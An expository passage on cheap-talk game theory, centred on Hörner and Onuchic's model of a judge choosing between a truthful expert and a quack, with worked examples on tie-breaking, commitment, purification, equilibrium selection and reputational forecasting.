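All three rules favour the more extreme speaker in every row, but they differ widely in how much. When the messages are 0.9 and 1, the judge chooses him nearly four times in five under the min rule and only a little over half the time under the smooth rule. The quack does equally well under all three rules, and so does the judge. The theory therefore predicts that a judge in this equilibrium leans towards extreme claims on average, by the amount ζ requires. It makes no prediction about any particular pair of messages, and Hörner and Onuchic call it somewhat arbitrary to extrapolate from one rule.

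### The judge's indifference and the quack's

In a tie, the judge is indifferent after she has heard both messages and seen her signal. The quack is indifferent earlier, when he chooses his message without knowing the state or her signal, because each message gives him Π on average.

When there is a tie, the judge is indifferent between the speakers, so she can choose either with any probability without making herself worse off. These probabilities determine which message is best for the quack, so she can set them to make him indifferent among messages. He is then willing to send every message as often as the expert does, which makes the judge indifferent in a tie. An equilibrium needs both kinds of indifference to hold at once.

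Other models of cheap talk use a similar device. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study a single sender whose preferences, like those of the speakers here, don't depend on the state. In one of their examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, with equal odds for each. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1 and 0 if he passes neither. He will pass a reform only if he is at least 75 percent sure it is good, and at exactly 75 percent he is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing.

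If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. In equilibrium, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and a third of the time when reform 1 is good. On hearing this recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly 75 percent sure that reform 2 is good. He then passes it half the time and otherwise does nothing, which gives the think tank an average payoff of 1. The think tank also gets 1 from recommending reform 1, because he always follows that recommendation, so it is willing to send either message. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) contains a similar example, in which the receiver is indifferent between two actions after each of two signals. He chooses between them with equal probability, which leaves the sender indifferent between the signals in both states.

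The think tank has to mislead the lawmaker some of the time to make him indifferent. In the judge's game, ties arise even though the expert reports the exact state, because the quack's guesses create doubt. The judge also differs from the lawmaker in having a private signal. When the receiver has no such signal, a sender who cares only about the receiver's action ranks the messages the same way whatever he knows, so all the messages he uses must be equally good for him, as Lipnowski and Ravid stress. In the judge's game, this is true of the quack, but the expert can predict from the state which messages the judge's signal is likely to rule out, so different messages are best for him in different states.

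Randomising can also be wasteful. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) considers a single sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action and differs from one action to the next. Under a further technical condition, any cheap-talk outcome in which the messages affect the receiver's action is inefficient. For example, when the lawmaker is indifferent, he could pass reform 2 every time without making himself worse off, and the think tank would be better off. But the think tank would then always recommend reform 2, and he would learn nothing from its recommendation. The judge's randomising isn't wasteful in this way, because when she breaks a tie differently, one speaker gains exactly what the other loses.

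The quack would not be indifferent if he knew the state. The following table gives his chance of winning for each message and state in the three-state example, when the expert is truthful and *a* = 2/3.

| Quack says | State is −1 | State is 0 | State is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/18 |
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/18 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/18 |

The quack sees only the last column, where all messages do equally well. If he knew the state, he would do best in every column by naming it.

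## Why the judge cannot do better, and what she learns

As long as the expert tells the truth, the judge and the quack play the zero-sum truth-telling game, in which the quack's payoff Π is the judge's error rate.

If the quack copies the distribution of states, the judge errs with probability at least Π, because she can do no better than toss a coin when both messages are consistent. If she breaks ties by a rule that satisfies the indifference condition, no message gives the quack more than a probability Π of being chosen. Π is therefore the value of the game, so the judge does equally well in every equilibrium in which the expert is truthful, whichever selection rule she uses.

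It also means that she gains nothing by publicly committing to a rule in advance. In the three-state example, if she promised to toss a coin in every tie, or always to pick the more extreme speaker, the quack would win 1/3 of the time instead of the 5/18 he gets in equilibrium.

### A bound on every way of questioning the speakers

So far we have assumed that the expert tells the truth, but he also chooses what to say, and he wants the same thing as the judge. A judge who can commit to rules in advance might try to use this by asking the speakers about their roles, letting them answer each other over several rounds, or rewarding a quack who admits to being one. Hörner and Onuchic show with a single argument that no such scheme helps her.

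The argument starts from the revelation principle, a standard result about designing rules for people with private information. In any procedure the judge sets up, each speaker acts on what he knows. She could instead ask each speaker privately for his role and his information, then take the actions he would have taken. Answering honestly would serve him as well as his own strategy did, so it is enough to consider procedures in which both speakers report their role and information to the judge and neither gains by lying.

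Next, suppose the expert answers honestly even when a lie would serve him better. This assumption removes a constraint on the judge, so it can only help her.

When both speakers claim to be the expert, the judge's procedure must pick one of them using their two reported numbers and her own signal. This part of the procedure is therefore a selection rule of the kind she uses in the truth-telling game. Against any such rule, a quack who claims expertise has some way of choosing a number that wins with probability at least Π. For honesty to be his best choice, confessing must also win with probability at least Π. But if he confesses and wins, the judge has picked a man she knows to be the quack. Her error rate is therefore at least Π under every procedure, and the truth-telling equilibrium already achieves that rate without any commitment.

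A scheme that does extract confessions makes the last step easier to see. Suppose the noise width is 0.5, so Π is 5/24. The judge promises that if exactly one speaker confesses, she will pick him with probability 5/24 and the other speaker with probability 19/24. If both claim expertise, she will use the max rule. The quack is then willing to confess, so the judge knows for certain which speaker is the expert. But she must still pick the quack with probability 5/24, because he would lie if his chance were any lower.

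The bound covers a longer debate about the same fact, since that is just another procedure, but it does not cover questions about several unrelated facts. At a noise width of 0.5, a quack who spreads his guesses evenly passes one check 41.7 percent of the time and both of two independent checks 17.4 percent of the time. Hörner and Onuchic leave open how much a judge would gain from such questions.

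### Commitment in neighbouring models

The listener also gains nothing from commitment in some models of persuasion where the speaker can show only part of his evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, give the example of a speaker whose results in two tasks are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. He wants to persuade the listener that they add up to at least 1, but he can show her only one. If she accepts any result above 1/2, she errs a quarter of the time. The best rule is to accept only results of at least 2/3, and she then errs a sixth of the time.

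The judge does not have to bind herself to this rule. Suppose the speaker shows 0.6. Under the rule he would have shown a result of 2/3 or more if he had one, so his other result is below 2/3. If he chose at random which of the two to show, the other has only a two in five chance of being 0.4 or higher, so she is right to refuse him. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no optimal rule in their model requires the listener to bind herself, and that she never needs to randomise.

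In *Evidence Games* (2017), Hart, Kremer and Perry study an agent who chooses which pieces of evidence to disclose and always wants the highest possible reward, and a principal who wants the reward to fit the evidence the agent really has. They show that, under natural conditions, the outcome is the same whether the principal sets the reward after the disclosure or commits to a policy beforehand.

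The reason is different in each case. The contest between the judge and the quack is zero-sum, but a dispute over evidence need not be, because the speaker and the listener both want her to accept his request when it is justified. The evidence models instead restrict which lies the speaker can tell, whereas a quack can name any number.

Commitment can still help a speaker. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication (2024)* discusses a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With cheap talk, the prosecutor never obtains a conviction. If he can commit in advance to an investigation and to reporting its result, he can obtain one 60 percent of the time. His commitment changes what his messages mean, whereas the judge who picks between two speakers could commit only to how she responds.

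### When the second speaker hears the first

Some changes to the procedure make the judge worse off. Hörner and Onuchic analyse a version in which she chooses at random who speaks first, and the second speaker hears the first before answering. They assume ε̄ is below ¼, so the judge is fairly well informed.

In the equilibrium they describe, the expert tells the truth in either position. The judge picks the first speaker if his message is consistent with her signal, and the second speaker otherwise. If the quack speaks first, he draws his message uniformly from between −(1 − 2ε̄) and 1 − 2ε̄, where messages are most likely to be consistent with her signal. If he speaks second, he has just heard the true state and sends a message within 2ε̄ of it.

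Her rule is optimal because a quack spreads his messages over a smaller range when he speaks second. With ε̄ = 0.1, that range has length at most 0.4, compared with 1.6 when he speaks first. So when both messages are consistent and the first is moderate, the quack is four times as likely to have spoken second as first. If the first message lies outside the range a quack uses when speaking first, its sender must be the expert.

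The quack wins only if he speaks first and his message passes, which it does with probability ε̄. He is equally likely to speak first or second, so his chance of being selected is ε̄/2, compared with ε̄/2 − ε̄²/6 when the speakers talk at the same time. The judge's error rate rises by the difference, from 4.8 to 5 percent at ε̄ = 0.1 and from 9.3 to 10 percent at ε̄ = 0.2.

The loss is small, but no equilibrium with a truthful expert avoids it. The second speaker can repeat or imitate what he has just heard, so his agreement with the judge's signal is poor evidence that he is the expert, and she has to distrust him. Her distrust makes the first speaker's position safer than it should be. A quack who speaks first can keep to moderate messages, and the judge can no longer make those messages less attractive by how she breaks ties. Hörner and Onuchic find that if one speaker is slightly more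 likely to be the expert at the outset, a judge who must hear the two in turn should let that speaker go first.

### If the judge could pick nobody, or charge for false claims

The bound depends on the judge having to pick someone and on no money changing hands. If she could pick nobody, she could threaten to reject both speakers when both claim to be experts. The quack would then have no reason to lie, so he would no longer need a reward of Π for confessing.

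The judge would have to commit in advance to rejecting both speakers if both claim expertise. Once they have done so, she would rather pick one at random, with an even chance of finding the expert, than pick nobody and get nothing. A quack who expected her to relent would go on lying. Even if she did commit, an expert who expects the quack to claim expertise cannot win by claiming it too, since she would reject them both. The expert may as well keep quiet, and she would then pick the quack every time.

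Economists have studied the same difficulty under the name King Solomon's dilemma, after the biblical king who had to decide which of two women was a child's mother when only the women knew. Glazer and Ma (1989), in *Efficient allocation of a "prize"*, solved it with payments, assuming that the true mother would pay more for the child than the other woman would.

A scheme of this type can work as follows. Suppose that the child is worth 100 to its mother and 40 to the other woman, and that both women know this. The king asks the first woman whether the child is hers. If she says no, the second woman gets the child. If she says yes, the second woman can either accept this or pay 70 for the child, in which case the first woman pays a fine of 5. If the first woman is the mother, she can safely say yes, because the second woman would not pay 70 for a child worth 40 to her. If the second woman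 is the mother, she would pay 70, so the first woman says no to avoid the fine. In both cases the mother gets the child and nobody pays anything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2024) point out in *Magical Implementation* that the game Glazer and Ma constructed has only this outcome in equilibrium, so it has no counterpart to the expert who gives way.

That guarantee fails with more than two claimants. Bag and Sabourian (2004), in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*, showed that the same mechanism then also has equilibria in which the prize goes to the wrong person, and they modified the mechanism to remove those equilibria. Perry and Reny, in *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, gave a mechanism for many claimants that works when everyone knows that the claimant who values the prize most knows that he does.

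Solomon's price would not help the judge, because being picked is worth the same to both speakers. But her signal would let her charge them differently. Suppose ε̄ is 0.5 and anyone who claims expertise must pay a fine if his number is inconsistent with her signal. A truthful expert never pays. The quack's best guess is inconsistent half the time, so he does better to confess if the fine is larger than the value of being picked. She could then pick the expert every time, without ever rejecting both speakers. But because claims could then cost money, the game would no longer be one of cheap talk.

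Glazer and Rubinstein consider disputes without payments, in which both parties know the facts and value the prize equally. Their principal can withhold the prize from both, and he knows the procedure that a party without a valid claim uses to search for a lie. When the parties disagree, he looks for a claimant who could not have arrived at his statement by that procedure, but whose rival could have arrived at hers. This can identify the honest party every time, but only if the parties don't think strategically. A party who understood the principal's reasoning might find a lie that defeated it.

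### What the judge learns about the state

The judge's aim is to pick the expert, but she also learns about the state as she does so. She becomes certain of it whenever the quack's message fails the check, which happens with probability

1 − ε̄ + ε̄²/3.

The January version of Hörner and Onuchic's paper gave a different formula, 1 − ε̄²/3, which is too high. At ε̄ = 0.5 it gives 91.7 percent, but the correct figure is 7/12, or 58.3 percent.

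If both messages are consistent, she thinks that each is equally likely to be the state. She picks the expert in half of these cases and in all the others, which gives the familiar chance of success,

1 − ε̄/2 + ε̄²/6,

or 19/24 at ε̄ = 0.5.

The judge uses her signal only to rule out messages. Suppose that ε̄ is 0.5, the expert truthfully says 0.7 and the quack says 0.3. If her signal is 0.9, she can rule out 0.3, so she is certain that the state is 0.7. If her signal is 0.6, she can rule out neither message and considers them equally likely to be true. She holds these same beliefs after any signal that rules out neither message.

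The judge discovers extreme states more often than moderate ones, because fewer of the quack's guesses lie close to them. At ε̄ = 0.5, she becomes certain of the state three quarters of the time when it is 1 or −1, but only half the time when it is 0. The ratio of these two probabilities grows with the noise, from about 1.17 at ε̄ = 0.25 to 1.5 at 0.5 and 2 at 1.

A better informed judge learns the exact state more often. Before the speakers talk, no judge knows the state exactly, except in the limiting case of a signal at the edge of its range. Afterwards, a judge with ε̄ = 0.1 knows it 90 percent of the time, and a judge with ε̄ = 1 knows it a third of the time. Hörner and Onuchic suggest that unreliable news sources could widen differences in knowledge among their audiences in this way.

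Certainty is a crude measure, though, since a judge who has narrowed the state down to two numbers has also learned something. Hörner and Onuchic therefore calculate how much the messages reduce the variance of her beliefs, which is the average squared error of her best estimate. On average, the reduction is

ε̄²/3 − ε̄³/3 + ε̄⁴/10.

This rises with ε̄, so by this measure the worse informed judge gains more.

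| Noise width ε̄ | Certain of the state | Variance before the messages | Variance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.3% | 0.0032 | 0.0002 | 0.0030 |
| 0.25 | 77.1% | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0160 |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 0.0625 | 0.0146 | 0.0479 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.1667 | 0.0667 | 0.1000 |

To see why both results hold, take a judge whose signal has narrowed the state down to an interval of length L. Every point in it is equally likely, so the variance is L²/12. The quack's message falls inside the interval with probability L/2. When it does, she is left with two equally likely numbers, and the variance is a quarter of the squared distance between them. The average squared distance between two random points in the interval is L²/6, so the expected variance after the messages is L/2 · L²/24 = L³/48. The messages have removed

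L²/12 − L³/48 = (L²/12) · (1 − L/4).

The last factor is the share of the judge's uncertainty that the messages remove. This share is larger for a well informed judge because her shorter interval lets her catch the quack more often, but she has little uncertainty to remove. As L increases, the factor L²/12 grows faster than the share shrinks, so the total amount removed rises until L reaches 2, the length of the whole range of states. A judge with a longer interval is still left with more uncertainty after hearing the messages.

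In the same equilibrium, the judge can guess that the state is the number named by the speaker she picks. She is then right whenever she picks the expert, which happens 79.2 percent of the time at ε̄ = 0.5. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no guess in any equilibrium of the game is right more often.

The proof shows that any method of guessing the state gives the judge a way to pick the expert at least as often as she guesses correctly. The state can take any value in a continuous range, so she can guess it exactly only if a speaker's message, assuming he is the expert, narrows it to one number or a limited list of numbers. Suppose she picks the speaker whose message points to her guess. If the guess is right, she has almost certainly picked the expert, because the quack chose his message without knowing the state and has no chance of pointing to it exactly. No equilibrium lets her pick the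 expert more than 1 − Π of the time, so she cannot guess the state correctly more often than that. When the expert reports only the sign of the state, she still picks him 68.8 percent of the time at ε̄ = 0.5, but she has no chance of guessing the exact state.

The theorem concerns only how often the judge is exactly right, not how far off she is on average. A judge who wanted to keep her squared error small would guess the midpoint between two consistent messages, even though she would know it was wrong.

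Commitment could improve the judge's knowledge of the state, though it cannot improve her choice of speaker. Under the scheme that rewards confession, the quack identifies himself, and the expert gains nothing by misreporting the state. The judge would then learn the state every time, but only if she kept her promise to pick the self-declared quack five times in 24.

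## Whether an equilibrium built on indifference can be relied on

The truth-telling equilibrium requires the judge and the quack to choose among their options in particular proportions, even though those options are equally good for them. The judge would lose nothing by breaking ties differently, nor would the quack by always naming the same number. Babbling is also an equilibrium, and the rules of the game don't prevent the players from ending up in it instead.

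### When the proportions are slightly off

In the three-state example, a judge who breaks ties with roughly the right probabilities loses little. She should pick the more extreme speaker in two thirds of the ties between different messages. If she does so only 61.7 percent of the time, five points too few, the quack does best by always saying 0, and he wins 29.4 percent of the time instead of 27.8. If she errs by five points in the other direction, he does best with 1 or −1 and wins 28.6 percent of the time.

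The judge would also have a reason to correct herself, because once the quack says 0 too often, she strictly prefers the more extreme speaker in a tie. But she may overcorrect. If she starts picking the more extreme speaker every time, the quack moves to the extremes, and their strategies may circle around the equilibrium without settling there.

A quack who mixes his messages in the wrong proportions doesn't harm the judge as long as she keeps to two thirds, because they all do equally well when she does.

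The expert's honesty is more robust than either of these. The next table gives his chance of selection against each message the quack might send, if the judge tosses a coin when the speakers say the same thing or both fail her check. The results for a state of −1 mirror those for a state of 1.

| State | Expert says | Quack says −1 | Quack says 0 | Quack says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (true) | 100% | 83.3% | 50% |
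| 1 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 16.7% |
| 1 | −1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 (true) | 66.7% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 0 | 1 or −1 | 50% | 33.3% | 50% |

Telling the truth beats every lie by at least 1/6, whatever the quack says. It remains strictly best for the expert if the judge replaces two thirds with any other probability between 0 and 1. In this example, wrong probabilities therefore affect how often the judge is right, but they don't give the expert a reason to lie.

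Honesty is less secure in the benchmark, because the expert can change his report by a tiny amount. Suppose ε̄ is 1, the judge follows the max rule and the quack always says 0.5. An expert who knows the state is 0.49 could raise his chance of being chosen from about 45 to 55 percent by saying 0.51, which makes him the more extreme speaker.

### Purification

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered an interpretation of mixed equilibria, known as purification, in which nobody has to randomise. As Barton (2025) explains in *Robust Communication*, each player's payoffs differ slightly from the stated ones in a way that only he knows. He then almost always has a single best option, but his choice looks random to the others, who can't see the difference. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every equilibrium is the limit of equilibria of this kind as the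 private differences shrink to zero.

Cheap-talk games are among the exceptions to "almost all", so the theorem doesn't settle the matter here. But the three-state example is easy to purify by hand. Suppose the judge slightly prefers either bold or cautious speakers. Picking the expert is worth 1 to her, and picking the more extreme speaker is worth an extra amount drawn uniformly between −0.03 and 0.03. Only she knows this amount.

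Now suppose the quack says 0 slightly too often, with probability 33.8 percent, and says 1 and −1 with probability 33.1 percent each. In a tie, the more extreme speaker is then the expert with probability 50.5 percent, and the other speaker is the expert with probability 49.5 percent. Taste aside, picking the more extreme speaker is therefore worth 0.01 more to the judge. She picks him unless her taste against him is stronger than that, and she ends up picking him in exactly two thirds of cases. She never randomizes between different messages, but the quack faces the same odds as before.

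The quack can also have private tastes. Suppose he gets an extra payoff between −0.03 and 0.03 from saying 0. A third of quacks will then say 0 if the judge picks the more extreme speaker 68.7 percent of the time instead of 66.7, and an equally small taste can determine whether the others say 1 or −1. Almost every quack then strictly prefers what he says. Tastes this small don't change what the expert says, because lying would lower his chance of selection by more than 15 percentage points.

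Many small reasons that the other players don't see can produce the required proportions, which answers the first two objections. If the errors in the judge's signal are smooth rather than uniform, the quack still has to mix, but the judge doesn't need even these reasons. Hörner and Onuchic show that her signal then almost always gives her a strict preference.

### Senders who do not care about the state

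Purification fails in some well-known models of cheap talk with a single sender that also rely on indifference. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) consider a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The network wants its audience to think both scandals are serious but cares four times as much about the first, so its payoff is 4a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the audience's estimates of their seriousness.

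The network can still convey something by saying which scandal is worse, if the audience interprets the comparison correctly. The possible pairs of values form a square, and a line through its centre separates the pairs for which the network plays up the first scandal from those for which it plays up the second. If all pairs are equally likely, a line with a slope of about 0.36 makes the two messages equally attractive to the network. Playing up the first scandal leads the audience to estimate the two values at 0.56 and 0.26, and playing up the second leads to estimates of 0.44 and 0.74. Both pairs of estimates are worth 2.5 to the network, so it has no reason to lie.

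Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that a line can always divide the possible states so that the speaker gets the same payoff from reporting either side. This holds for any continuous preferences over the audience's estimates, as long as there are at least two dimensions and the audience knows the speaker's preferences. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank that recommends one of two reforms to a lawmaker also gets the same payoff from either recommendation.

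But the network has no reason to tell the truth either. Suppose its weight on the first scandal is between 3.9 and 4.1, and only the network knows the exact value. The network always plays up the first scandal if the weight is above 4 and the second if it is below 4, so its message reveals its preferences but nothing about the scandals. Diehl and Kuzmics proved in 2021 that slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences eliminates every informative equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) discuss this result in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*. Barton extends the result to games with finitely many actions, such as the think tank's.

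Chakraborty and Harbaugh had considered uncertainty about the sender's preferences. They found that the sender can still convey some information if there are only a few possible preferences, or if one is much more likely than the rest, but neither case covers a continuous range of preferences.

A sender who cares a little about the state can restore communication. Barton's examples include a salesperson with some sympathy for the buyer and a broker who slightly dislikes lying. Steg and colleagues study senders of this kind, assuming two states and a receiver who knows the sender's preferences. When the think tank doesn't care which reform is good, it can get any payoff from 0 to 1 in equilibrium, but only the equilibria that give it exactly 0 or 1 are robust to a slight concern for the state. Steg and colleagues prove that the sender's highest payoff is always robust in this sense.

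### What the criticism means for the judge's game

None of these papers studies a judge who chooses between two speakers, so we can only infer how they bear on her game. Much of the criticism doesn't seem to apply to it.

The network was vulnerable because its audience could be unsure how it weighed one scandal against the other. A speaker facing the judge is either picked or not, so he prefers whichever message gives him the better chance, however much he wants to be picked. Uncertainty about how much he wants it therefore doesn't change which message the quack or the expert prefers.

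Barton attributes the fragility to the sender's information being of no use to him. The network could send its two messages in the same overall proportions without looking at the scandals and do just as well. The expert would do worse if he ignored the state. In the three-state example, he wins 72.2 percent of the time by telling the truth, but only 50 percent if he says each number a third of the time regardless of the state. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) treats a receiver's private information as a disturbance that harms the sender's best equilibrium in some problems but not in others. In the judge's game, the expert benefits from honesty because the judge has private information.

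Even the slightest private taste for a particular message determines what the quack says. This does little damage because his messages never carried information about the state. Only the frequency of each message matters, and in the purified example a small change in the judge's odds is enough to restore the right frequencies.

Lyu and Suen (2022) point out in *Information Design in Cheap Talk* that the sender's indifference determines how the receiver breaks ties in Lipnowski and Ravid's model, and that this is unnecessary when the sender's preferences depend on the state. The judge faces both kinds of speaker. She has to break ties so that the quack stays indifferent, while the expert can have a strict preference.

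How strongly the expert prefers the truth depends on the judge's rule. In the benchmark, his loss from a small lie is roughly proportional to the size of the lie. With ε̄ = 1 and the max rule, an expert who knows that the state is 0 lowers his chance of being picked by about one percentage point if he says 0.1, even if the judge always picks him when both messages fail her check. If she tosses a coin in those cases, he loses about two points. A weak enough taste for reporting large numbers would therefore leave his report at exactly 0. But Hörner and Onuchic prove that the truth is the expert's unique best reply only for the max and min rules. For other rules that keep the quack indifferent, and in their general model, they prove only that no lie does better than the truth. Even a slight taste for large numbers might then make the expert lie.

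### Choosing among the equilibria

Hörner and Onuchic single out the truth-telling equilibrium because it is the best one for the judge. It is also the best one for the expert on average, because he wins exactly when she is right. Neither gains by being the only one to abandon babbling, but both gain if they abandon it together. If the babbling speakers draw their numbers uniformly from between −1 and 1, the quack is already doing what he does in the truth-telling equilibrium, so only the expert and the judge have to change. This is a good reason to expect truth-telling between people who can coordinate, though it is no guarantee.

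Game theorists have proposed many refinements, which are extra conditions meant to rule out implausible equilibria. The best known for games with an informed sender is the intuitive criterion, which concerns messages that nobody sends in a given equilibrium. If only certain types of sender could gain from such a message, the receiver should conclude that one of those types sent it. The equilibrium fails if one of them would then want to send the message.

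Restricting how the receiver may respond to unexpected messages has almost no effect in cheap talk. Babbling speakers can use every available message, so the receiver never hears an unexpected one. Even if some message goes unused, it is no harder to send than the others, and she may respond to it as she does to them.

Steg and colleagues describe a test that Farrell designed specifically for cheap talk. An equilibrium fails the test if every type in some group of sender types would gain by revealing that it belongs to the group, and no type outside the group would gain from making the same claim. The test rules out very little when all types want the same thing, and it doesn't make the claim "I am the expert" credible in the judge's game.

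*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) compares whole equilibria instead. One example is a labour market in which an able worker produces 2, a less able one produces 1, and education costs the able worker half as much per unit. Employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. In one equilibrium, the able worker buys one unit of education, just enough to deter imitation, and ends up with 1.5, while the less able worker gets 1. In another, nobody buys education, and everyone earns 1.99 if only one worker in a hundred is less able.

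The intuitive criterion selects the first equilibrium no matter how rare the less able workers are. Zeng argues that an employer who meets a worker without education should find the second equilibrium more persuasive as an explanation, because both types of worker prefer it.

Types may also disagree about which equilibrium they prefer. Zeng asks whether the reluctant types would switch once the others had. If the receiver knows who has switched, she judges those who remain more harshly, which may make switching the better choice for the next type, and then the next. One equilibrium is more persuasive than another if all the types that send some message in the other can be led to switch in this way. Because the comparison doesn't depend on unexpected messages, it can select among cheap-talk equilibria. But it can also be cyclic, with no equilibrium more persuasive than all the others.

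Zeng defines persuasiveness for one sender and one receiver, so it applies to the judge's game only by analogy. In the three-state example, the expert wins 50 percent of the time when both speakers babble. When he tells the truth, he wins 77.8 percent of the time in an extreme state and 61.1 percent in the moderate one, so he would switch from babbling to telling the truth in every state. The quack would rather keep the babbling equilibrium, but once the judge expects a truthful expert and checks both messages against her signal, the quack wins 27.8 percent of the time whatever he says.

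## Other ways of getting the truth from competing senders

The judge has a hint about the state and can break ties as she likes, so she can get the truth from an expert who only wants her to pick him. Many listeners have neither advantage. Whether their advisers tell them the truth depends on which advisers are informed, what they want, and what could expose a lie.

### Senders who want a good reputation

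An adviser may care about a listener's opinion of him rather than her choices. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who receives a noisy signal about the state. More able experts receive more accurate signals, but this expert doesn't know his own ability. After he sends a message, an evaluator observes the state and updates her opinion of his ability by Bayes' rule. His payoff is higher when her opinion is better.

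Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals are continuous and carry some information about the speaker's ability, honest reporting is generically impossible, even though the listener will compare the speaker's report with the facts. Honest reporting may be an equilibrium for some prior beliefs and preferences, but an arbitrarily small change to them can destroy it.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 2006), a companion paper, explains the temptation with normally distributed signals. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2 percent, and a forecaster has a signal of 4 percent that is as precise as this shared expectation. His best estimate is then 3 percent. If the market assumes his forecasts are honest, it will infer from a forecast of 3 that his signal was 4. But the market will think better of him the closer his signal turns out to be to actual growth, which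 he expects to be 3. He wants the market to believe his signal was 3, so he forecasts 2.5.

The market understands this temptation, so he can't fool it in equilibrium. He can still say whether his signal was above or below 2. If the standard deviation of growth around the shared expectation is one percentage point, "above" raises the market's estimate to 2.56, whether his signal was 2.1 or 5. The estimate is right on average, but the market misses most of what he knows. He would be honest if the market could commit to judging him by the size of his error alone.

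Honesty is easier to sustain with only two states and two signals. If an expert of average ability is right 70 percent of the time, he reports truthfully as long as the prior probability of each state is between 30 and 70 percent. If one state has a prior probability of 80 percent, an expert whose signal points to the other state still gives the first a 63 percent chance, so he names the first.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also find two special cases in which speakers are still honest with continuous signals. In the first, the states lie evenly around a circle, so speakers have no centre to lean towards. In the judge's game, such a circle would make every message equally likely to pass her check, and tossing a coin to break ties would be enough to keep the quack indifferent. In the second, the signal is either exactly right or pure noise, so only a report of the signal itself has any chance of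 being exactly right.

### Paying by belief and paying by choice

Hörner and Onuchic attribute the difference between their result and this one to the judge's power to choose. In a tie, the judge thinks the two speakers are equally likely to be the expert. If each speaker's payoff were the probability she assigns to his being the expert, each would get ½, as with a coin toss, and the quack would lean towards the centre. When she has to pick one of them, she can hold the same belief and still pick the more extreme speaker more than half the time.

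If a speaker's payoff is the judge's belief that he is the expert, an extreme message can give a higher payoff in a tie only if the judge thinks its sender is more likely to be the expert. This requires the quack to send extreme messages less often than the expert does. In the three-state example with a truthful expert, the quack is indifferent between his messages only if he says 0 half the time, and −1 and 1 a quarter of the time each. In a tie, the judge then thinks that the more extreme speaker is the expert with probability 2/3. She would break the tie with the same odds if she had to pick a speaker, but here the odds result from the quack's pandering.

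In this example, the expert still does best to tell the truth, provided the judge considers the speakers equally likely to be the expert when both messages fail her check. His payoffs are the same as before, except that they depend on her beliefs instead of her choices. The judge even benefits from the pandering. She would be right 75 percent of the time if the speakers cared only about her opinion and she then picked the speaker more likely to be the expert, compared with 72.2 percent when they want to be picked.

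So payoffs based on belief do not always rule out honesty. They generically do when the expert's own information is noisy and continuous, whereas in Hörner and Onuchic's general model even an imperfectly informed expert tells the truth. Hörner and Onuchic consider payoffs based on belief right for people who value esteem for its own sake, and payoffs based on choice right when an employer hires someone or an audience decides which source to follow.

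Rivalry alone doesn't change how experts behave when their payoff depends on the evaluator's beliefs about their abilities. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider experts who care about how their abilities compare with those of their rivals. If their signals are independent conditional on the state, each expert behaves as he would alone, because his message doesn't affect the evaluator's opinion of anyone else. They point out that this result doesn't cover markets where the expert with the best reputation gets the whole reward, which is how the judge rewards her speakers.

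The temptation can also change direction if an expert knows how able he is. More able experts have more extreme estimates on average, so an expert may exaggerate to look able. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove this for normally distributed signals when the evaluator expects the expert to report his best estimate.

A sender may instead want to seem honest. *Informal communication* (Olszewski, 2004) studies a single sender with this concern and a receiver who, like the judge, has private information. If the sender cares enough about seeming honest, he reveals what he knows in the only equilibrium, whereas the judge's game always has a babbling equilibrium too. The receiver may have to ask about things that don't matter for her decision to get this result. If the sender cares less about seeming honest, the same questions may give him a reason to lie.

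### Forecasting contests

Contests push forecasts away from what everyone expects. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a very large number of forecasters competing for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest to the outcome. The forecaster in the earlier example again has a signal of 4 and a best estimate of 3. If he moves slightly above 3, his chance of being right hardly falls, because 3 is the peak of his beliefs. But he would share the prize with noticeably fewer honest rivals, because they cluster around 2. He therefore forecasts more than 3.

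Once everyone exaggerates, the rivals are more spread out, and there is less to gain by moving further. In equilibrium, each forecaster gives his own signal the weight

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν),

where τ is the precision of his signal and ν is the precision of the shared expectation. An honest forecaster would give it the weight τ/(τ + ν). When the two precisions are equal, the weights are 0.618 and 0.5, so a signal of 4 leads to a forecast of 3.24.

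The market need not lose any information through this exaggeration, because anyone who knows the formula can work back from 3.24 to the signal of 4. Nobody can recover the signal from a report of "above" or "below". Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which higher forecasts tended to have more positive errors, as the contest model predicts.

The judge also rewards extreme messages, but she can set the reward to leave the quack indifferent. In the contest, the size of the reward depends on where rivals cluster, and it tempts informed forecasters to exaggerate. Contestants without private information behave much like the quack. When there are infinitely many of them, their forecasts have the same distribution as the state. These contestants spread out to avoid sharing the prize, while the quack varies his messages because any message he never sent would identify its sender as the expert.

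### Informed senders with known biases

In another group of models, two senders both know the state and want to influence what a decision-maker does. She knows which way each wants to sway her, so she can use each sender to check the other and doesn't need to find out who is the expert.

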